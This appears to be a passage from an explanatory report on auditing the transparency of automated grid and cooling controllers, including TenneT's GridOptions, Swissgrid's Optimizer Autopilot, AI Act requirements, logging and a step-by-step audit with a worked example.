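Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, offer a way to assess transparency. They use four objectives from TenneT's practice: the highest load after a failure, the number of open couplers, the number of layout changes and the hours spent away from the normal layout. They leave out the amount of switching between layouts, which their exact method can't handle.

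The method divides the day into blocks of consecutive hours during which the layout stays the same. For each way of dividing the day and each limit on open couplers, it finds the lowest peak load that any layout can achieve in each block. Comparing these results gives the complete Pareto front within fixed caps on open couplers and layout changes.

Groeneveld and colleagues tested the method on one very congested day. With the normal layout, a single failure could have loaded a line to 144 percent of its capacity. Once the line loads were available, the method found 83 different trade-offs in less than three minutes. The safest used five layout changes and kept every line at or below about 80 percent. Plans with a single change could also stay below 100 percent, but only if they avoided the normal layout all day.

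For comparison, the researchers ran an evolutionary search, which improves a population of plans by combining and altering them. Its best version found 9 of the 83 trade-offs, and none of its plans stayed below 100 percent. An operator who saw only those plans would conclude that switching couldn't prevent the overload, and might pay power plants unnecessarily.

The study doesn't include GridOptions, so it doesn't show how often TenneT's shortlist has such gaps. An auditor could run the exact method on a sample of past days and count the days when it finds a plan without overloads but the shortlist contains no such plan. The auditor would also need to check the results with the more exact load calculation, since the method simplifies the physics and treats the forecasts as certain.

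Even if operators saw the whole front, somebody would still have to choose which plans to show them. The 83 trade-offs correspond to almost 164 million different plans, or about two million for each trade-off.

### A good score without a bad plan

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with its users in the control room. All eight senior operators took part, but only three of them completed every measure:

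| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |

Task success measured how well operators completed 11 small steps with the tool. Four operators needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. Nobody failed a step. This shows that the operators could use the tool, but not that they could choose a good plan with it.

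The usability and workload scores are weaker evidence. The researchers chose two of the three operators for their very good results on the steps, and added the third, whose results were less good, as a check. Each operator did only a few tasks in an individual session, so a workload score of zero is little evidence of what the workload would be on a stormy evening with several lines near their limits. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation could give different results.

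More importantly, the test included no situation where the tool's advice was poor, so the scores can't show whether operators would notice a bad plan. Readers also can't tell whether a trust score of 69.2 is too high or too low without knowing how good the advice is.

A follow-up could include a plan that looks safe in the forecast but overloads a line if the sun shines a little more than expected. Operators might have trouble catching this because, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the tool still lacks uncertainty estimates. They also suggest letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis written with TenneT, describes advice that still flows in one direction and operators who have to search for information across fragmented systems.

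### Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, lets its software act. Production and consumption must match at every moment, and Swissgrid corrects any gap with balancing energy (also called control energy). It can order energy early from cheaper reserves, or leave the gap to the secondary reserve, which responds automatically but costs more on average. Ordering early depends on a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, Swissgrid may have to order energy in the opposite direction, which it calls a counter-activation.

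The Optimizer Autopilot predicts the gap with machine learning and looks for the cheapest mix of reserves. It began as an advisory tool that few people used. Steiner recounts in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that control-room staff doubted whether a machine could improve on their decades of experience. Using the tool also took a lot of time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to help raise usage until it could automate the process. The teams then turned the tool into an autopilot and put it into operation between January and May 2025.

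Automation solved the problem of time because operators no longer had to read and carry out each recommendation. Usage then rose, but that isn't evidence that operators understood the recommendations better or agreed with them more. The project's stated goal was to maximize the usage rate, which can be high because the advice is good or because nobody checks it.

In November 2025, Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a set of slides for companies in the electricity market, reported that the software performed 96 percent of activations. The slides compare its results with those of the operators:

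| | Change with the Autopilot |
|---|---|
| Average error in the forecast of the gap | −37% |
| Projected annual cost | −23% (from 256 to 198 million euros) |
| Use of the cheaper reserves | about +26% |
| Use of the secondary reserve | about −28% |
| Counter-activations | about +10% |

The last row shows the downside of the gains in the other rows. Because the Autopilot orders more energy early, it has to reverse more of its orders, and the presenters acknowledged that it takes "the riskier, but economically optimal path". Few companies describe a trade-off so openly. But readers can't tell from the figures how much the extra counter-activations lowered the cost, because better forecasts also lowered it.

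Other figures are harder to interpret. Swissgrid (2026) reported 22 percent fewer activations of secondary energy in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier, and attributed the drop partly to the Autopilot. But the Autopilot is designed to replace secondary energy with other kinds, so the drop doesn't show that the grid needed less balancing overall. The Autopilot also wasn't running for the first few months of that period. Procurement costs fell from 684.5 to 462.6 million francs in 2025, which Swissgrid (2026) attributes mainly to better purchasing processes and the Autopilot together.

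### What Swissgrid has published about reasons

According to Steiner, operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly check the Autopilot's results. The slides list real-time dashboards, a weekly performance newsletter, joint training and feedback channels. Swissgrid's web page for the project, *Optimizer Autopilot*, includes a picture of a forecast of the energy needed.

Neither Steiner nor the slides describe a display that explains an individual activation or lists the offers the software did not select. Operators may well have such a display, since a company has little reason to publish every control-room screen, but an auditor would have to ask to see it.

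Swissgrid's descriptions also differ on how much the software does. Steiner writes that it decides which energy the grid needs and activates it fully automatically, while Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025* refers to "recommendations". The tool changed from one to the other during the year the report covers, which may explain the difference. But the two arrangements need different safeguards, so an assessor should watch a few activations and note whether anyone has to confirm them.

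On 1 January 2026, Switzerland introduced prices that encourage companies to help correct the national gap. A company and the Autopilot may now both respond to the same shortage and together overshoot. Swissgrid expected the new prices to be a fundamental challenge because its model had been trained on two years of data under the old ones. It planned to combine that model with one trained on recent data. The improvement in forecasts before November 2025 may therefore not have lasted, and operators need to see the forecast error of the past few days next to the current forecast.

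The remaining 4 percent of activations would be a good place to start an audit. If operators made them, their reasons could reveal situations the software handles badly. An auditor could calculate what the software would have done in each case and compare the costs.

The operators of the Google cooling system that Gamble and Gao described can leave AI control at any time, but they also need information to know when they should.

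### What rules and standards require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its duties to high-risk systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the Act's recitals is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A controller that only balances comfort against the electricity bill in an office would normally not be high-risk, and some conventional optimisation software may not count as AI.

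GridOptions is a harder case because its plans protect power lines, although it only advises. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say a comprehensive risk assessment, including legal requirements, is a necessary first step. Switzerland is not in the EU, so the Act would cover the Autopilot only in special circumstances, for example if people in the EU used its output.

An auditor should also check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date these high-risk duties start. The Act as adopted in 2024 set it at 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as critical infrastructure. Under the original rules, a system in service before the starting date generally comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. Many running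 controllers could therefore remain exempt for years.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for autonomous systems, sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. A system can score well for investigators and badly for users, so a supplier who claims "level 3" should say which audience that level applies to.

An assessor can turn these requirements into practical checks:

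| Provision | Requirement in brief | Check in the server hall |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | The system can record events automatically | Reconstruct a randomly chosen decision from the log alone |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Users receive enough information to interpret the output | Give the instructions to a new operator and ask what "Held at the 2 °C limit" means |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Time an operator taking over in a drill |
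| AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system assigns competent people to oversee it and keeps logs for at least six months | Ask for an entry from five months ago |
| IEEE 7001, level 3 for users | The system explains its latest action on request | Ask "Why 2 °C?" and compare the answer with a re-solve |
| IEEE 7001, level 4 for users | The system explains what it would do in a given situation | Ask what happens at 1.20 euros a degree (with λ = 1, the answer is 1.5 °C) |

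These articles don't mention weights or exchange rates. Annex IV of the Act comes closest, requiring the supplier's technical documentation to describe what the system optimises for and how relevant its parameters are. Authorities can demand that documentation, but the Act doesn't require the supplier to show its contents on the operator's screen. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions also excludes critical infrastructure. A buyer who wants operators to see the trade-off should make that a requirement in the contract.

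EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, classifies AI by its role. Level 1 assists people, level 2 works with them as a team, and level 3 is advanced automation. Viebahn and colleagues apply this scheme to the grid and place GridOptions at level 1. The Autopilot belongs at a higher level, but which one depends on how closely operators supervise it and whether they can override an activation in time. Because the levels describe how work is divided, operators may be unable to see the reasons for a system's decisions at any level.

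### A log that can answer questions

An auditor can check only what the controller recorded. For the hall with λ = 1 and the 2 °C limit, one entry might contain the following:

| Item | Entry at 14:05 |
|---|---|
| Measurements and price | 2 °C above target, 2 euros a degree |
| Forecast | Server load steady for two hours |
| Objective values | Energy 6 euros an hour, discomfort 1.6 points |
| Weights and limits in force | λ = 1, no more than 2 °C above target |
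| Active limits | 2 °C, multiplier 0.4 |
| Alternatives | 1 °C (total 8.4), 2.5 °C without the limit (7.5) |
| Command | Computed: cool by 3 °C. Sent: the same |
| Shown to the operator | "Held at the 2 °C limit" |
| Override | None |
| Software version | Controller 4.2 |

The log should include the message shown on the screen, because investigators may need to establish what the operator could have known. It should also record the software version, since a calculation can be repeated only if the program that performed it is still available.

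Storage is rarely an obstacle. At 2 kilobytes per entry and one entry every five minutes, the hall would produce about 210 megabytes a year. The hall should keep at least a full year of entries, since six months of winter records would show little about how the controller behaves in a heatwave.

If a tool only advises, the log should also contain all the options the tool offered, their order on the screen and the operator's choice. If operators always take the first option, they may be choosing by position.

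### The audit step by step

1. **Get the declared trade-off in writing.** It should list the objectives, weights and limits, with the people who approved them. If nobody can produce such a list, the audit already has its first finding.
2. **Pick the moments to examine.** Choose some at random and add every override and every broken limit. The supplier should have no say in the selection.
3. **Replay the decisions.** Give the declared problem the inputs from the log and compare its answer with the recorded command. For a learned controller, run the recorded version of its policy instead. This confirms which software was running, but the trade-off itself has to come from simulated or recorded results.
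4. **Compare declared and observed weights.** Use only periods without an active limit, and the prices the controller used at the time. For a controller with many objectives, this takes inverse optimal control.
5. **Compare the screen with the log.** Count how often the display named the limit that was really holding the controller back.
6. **Ask the operators.** At random moments during a shift, ask what the controller is pursuing and what is stopping it. A correct screen that nobody reads will fail this check.
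7. **Read the overrides.** Many overrides for the same reason suggest a missing objective or limit. A complete absence of overrides may mean that the controller works well or that nobody is watching, and the operators' answers in the previous step help to tell which.

### When the hall is colder than its weight

Suppose an auditor has only the temperature records for this hall, from the building's own thermometers, and the electricity tariff of 2 euros a degree. In 400 hours the hall stayed clear of its 2 °C limit, so no limit seems to have been active, and it averaged 1.25 °C above target. The implied weight is

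λ = 2 / (0.8 × 1.25) = 2

The declared weight is 1. At that weight and price, the hall should have been at its limit throughout those hours. Running it at 1.25 °C instead cost 1.50 euros an hour more in energy, or 600 euros in total.

Measurement error alone can't explain such a large gap. If the thermometers were wrong by 0.1 °C either way, λ would still lie between 1.85 and 2.17. But the average may combine two different settings. A hall that spent half the time at 0.75 °C and half at 1.75 °C would also average 1.25 °C, but the implied weights would be 3.33 and 1.43. The auditor should calculate λ for each hour and see whether it changes with the shift, the weather or the day of the week.

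It would still be too early to blame the objective, because several other causes can produce the same temperature:

| Possible cause | What happened | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong price in the audit | Cool outdoor air halved the cost to 1 euro a degree, and λ = 1 then gives 1.25 °C | The price in the controller's log |
| Wrong model | The controller planned for 2 °C, but the servers gave off less heat than it predicted | Planned and measured temperatures |
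| Faulty sensor | The controller's sensor read 0.75 °C too high, so the controller believed the hall was at its limit | A second thermometer beside the sensor |
| Equipment limit | The fans couldn't run any slower | Fan speed, compared with its minimum |
| Another system | A local safety system added cooling | Computed and sent commands |
| Approved change | Operators set λ to 2 and renewed it every shift | The log of changes |

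If a sensor were faulty or the controller's model were wrong, the controller's log would show the 2 °C limit as active even though the hall never reached it. The auditor, relying on the thermometers, would have sorted those hours into the wrong group. The controller should therefore record its active limits when it makes the decision, so that others don't have to infer them later.

The auditor can settle most of the remaining doubt with a replay, which solves the declared problem again using the logged price and readings. If the replay gives the recorded commands, the weight is 1 and something else is the cause. If only λ = 2 reproduces them, the software is using a different weight from the documented one. The auditor then has to find out how the weight changed, for example through a software update that restored an old setting. The Fahrenheit mistake is not the cause, because it would have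 cooled the hall to 0.77 °C.

Even then, the auditor shouldn't simply reset the weight to 1. If the hall now has the contract that penalises discomfort, λ = 2 is the better setting. Someone may have corrected the controller and forgotten the paperwork, in which case the owner should approve the new weight and update the record.
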